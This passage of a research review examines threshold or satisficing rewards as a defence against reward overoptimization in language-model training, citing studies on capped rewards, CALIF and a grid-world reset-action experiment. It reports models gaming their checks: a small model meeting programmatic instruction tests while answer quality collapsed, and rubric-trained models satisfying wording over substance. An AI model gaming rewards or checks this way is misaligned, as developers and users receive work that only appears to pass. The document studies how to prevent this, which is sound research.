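Both constraints apply to averages, so an individual answer can still fall far below the level. A policy that gave perfectly harmless answers two thirds of the time and the worst possible answers the rest of the time would average exactly −12. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer allows the same thing. A developer who needs every answer to pass must check each one separately.

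The floor also leaves the pressure on the main goal unchanged. An exploit that raises the helpfulness score without lowering the harmlessness score still increases the reward as much as before. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* names overoptimization as a question for future research.

The method's 22.3% margin in helpfulness over the leading rival was measured by a contest between outputs, and the threshold was also set partly by contest. For consistency between experiments, the researchers chose thresholds at which the model won or tied half of its comparisons on the constrained quality, which for harmlessness meant −12. The rival method had a higher win-or-tie rate on harmlessness, so part of the margin reflects a different balance between the two goals. Raising the threshold further increased harmlessness only slightly and reduced helpfulness somewhat, which supports using a threshold for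 ordinary prompts.

### Who sets the level

An outside judge's ratings can indicate where to set the threshold, as GPT-4's did for harmlessness. Fu and colleagues made a similar measurement for general quality and found that their reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference answer tracked the real win rate up to about 0.8, and less closely above that. A developer could cap the reward there. But such a measurement covers only the outputs the judge has seen, and training changes the outputs.

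A single threshold may also suit some prompts and not others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed considerably between prompts. They argue that pushing every prompt towards one global target causes reward hacking on prompts for which good images cannot score that high.

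Their account does not quite fit the training loss they criticize, which is a constant minus the score. Changing that constant does not change the direction of training, so the problem there is ordinary maximization. The argument does fit a pass-or-fail reward, because if only exploits can reach the threshold on some prompt, only exploits are rewarded. Ba and colleagues avoid this by generating images for each prompt before training and using the best combinations of scores as that prompt's target. Human evaluators preferred the resulting images nearly 80% of the time, but the method also discards unreliable reward models, so the targets may not fully explain this preference.

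Levels that depend on the model's own outputs are always within reach, but this also means they are not a standard of quality. If every answer to a prompt is harmful, the better-than-average ones still earn the full reward under Wang and colleagues' threshold. PAR likewise rewards an answer for improving on the old one, even if both are unacceptable. Requests that the model should refuse therefore need a level that does not depend on the model's outputs.

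### What the model gives up above the level

With a pass-or-fail level of 5 in the invented case, at most 18% of outputs are excellent, because training rewards excellent and acceptable outputs equally. If the developer could recognize and remove the exploit, maximizing the score would give an average of 8 instead of 4.44. A low threshold loses more quality when high scores measure quality more accurately.

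With a flat reward, the choice among passing outputs also depends heavily on the KL penalty, which keeps them in their original proportions. Without the penalty, a policy that always gave the exploit would get the same reward as one that always gave excellent answers, and which one training produced would be a matter of chance. This is a version of Armstrong's objection to satisficing agents. A developer who adopts a threshold reward should therefore keep the penalty, even though the threshold already limits the gain from high scores.

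Wang and colleagues measured how much capping worsened the results on one dataset with two decoding methods. One method trains a network to predict the final score, and the other applies the reward model directly to each candidate token.

| Reward | Predicted final score | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Capped score | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Soft threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

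Without alignment, the average was 2.95, so capping removed nearly all of the first method's improvement. They explain that a cap treats the best answers the same as good ones. With direct scoring, though, capping did slightly better than no shaping.

These figures come from the same reward model that guided the answers, and a cap is supposed to stop the policy from pursuing that model's highest scores. The fall in proxy score from 3.10 to 2.96 may therefore not be a loss of quality. In another experiment, the unshaped reward produced higher average scores as the researchers strengthened direct scoring, but GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the unaligned model's less than 40% of the time. Tight caps lowered the scores but gave better results with GPT-4. At the tightest cap, the researchers saw no reward hacking even with strong direct scoring.

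### When the cheapest way to pass is to fool the check

A threshold removes the reward for exceeding it, but a policy still earns the full reward for any output that reaches it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow instructions that a program can check. The trained model's answers met the stated requirements but neglected everything else. Its instruction-following score rose from 22.2 to 41.4, while its rating for response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and its average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

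The remedy was a method called CALIF, which sets a second threshold on a different signal. It adds a bonus only when an answer's likelihood under a reference model falls within a set range. Quality then stayed at 4.01, but the instruction score rose only to 28.8, about a third of the original gain. Without the lower limit, quality fell to 2.16 again, and without the upper limit it fell to 3.51.

The researchers also tried rewarding likelihood with no range. Answers grew to an average of 1,677 tokens and quality dropped to 1.91. This is unusually direct evidence for the satisficing approach, because the same signal hurt when training maximized it and helped when training only had to keep it within limits. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and the range had to be set correctly.

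Rubrics, lists of criteria for a language-model judge, are open to the same problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which models trained on rubrics learned to satisfy the wording while overall quality declined. Its method repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Another approach it describes omits some criteria at random at every training step, so the list the policy optimizes keeps changing.

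In principle, a low cap should make cheating unattractive when the real task pays more. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with PPO agents on two small grid-world tasks. Each agent had three needs, for new views, for picking up objects and for opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the relevant events relieved them. An agent's drive D was the sum of the squares of its needs, and at each step it earned the fall in D as a satiation reward. Over an episode these rewards add up to

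D at the start − D at the end,

which could never exceed 0.75. An agent could also earn up to one point for completing the task, which in one environment meant fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Some agents had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero.

| Task | Runs that learned it without the reset action | Runs that learned it with the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
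| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The satiation reward helped agents, but adding the reset action made it harmful. In one setting of the first task, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone. Adding the satiation reward raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1.

The reward favoured completing the task over failing. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and completing the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their behaviour remained close to random, and in two of four settings they pressed reset less often than a random policy would. So the problem was more a failure to learn the task than a clever cheat. Metoyer suggests that frequent small reliefs made it hard for the agents to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not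 test this explanation.

The bound did help when one training option was switched off. In that setting, agents offered an unbounded bonus for events picked up the key about 297 times per episode in all 20 runs, while no agent with the bounded reward fell into such a loop.

Metoyer registered predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was that agents would keep picking up keys repeatedly in the second task, but they did so only briefly. Another concerned the remedy, a small penalty for each press of the reset action. Metoyer expected agents to keep pressing and failing with a penalty of 0.1, but they learned the task in all 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 and 1 of 20 with no penalty.

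The study used only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, so it cannot show how often bounded rewards fail this way in larger systems. The remedy also depended on knowing which action was the cheat. If a language model's designers could identify every exploit well enough to penalize it, they could correct the score directly and would have much less need for a threshold.
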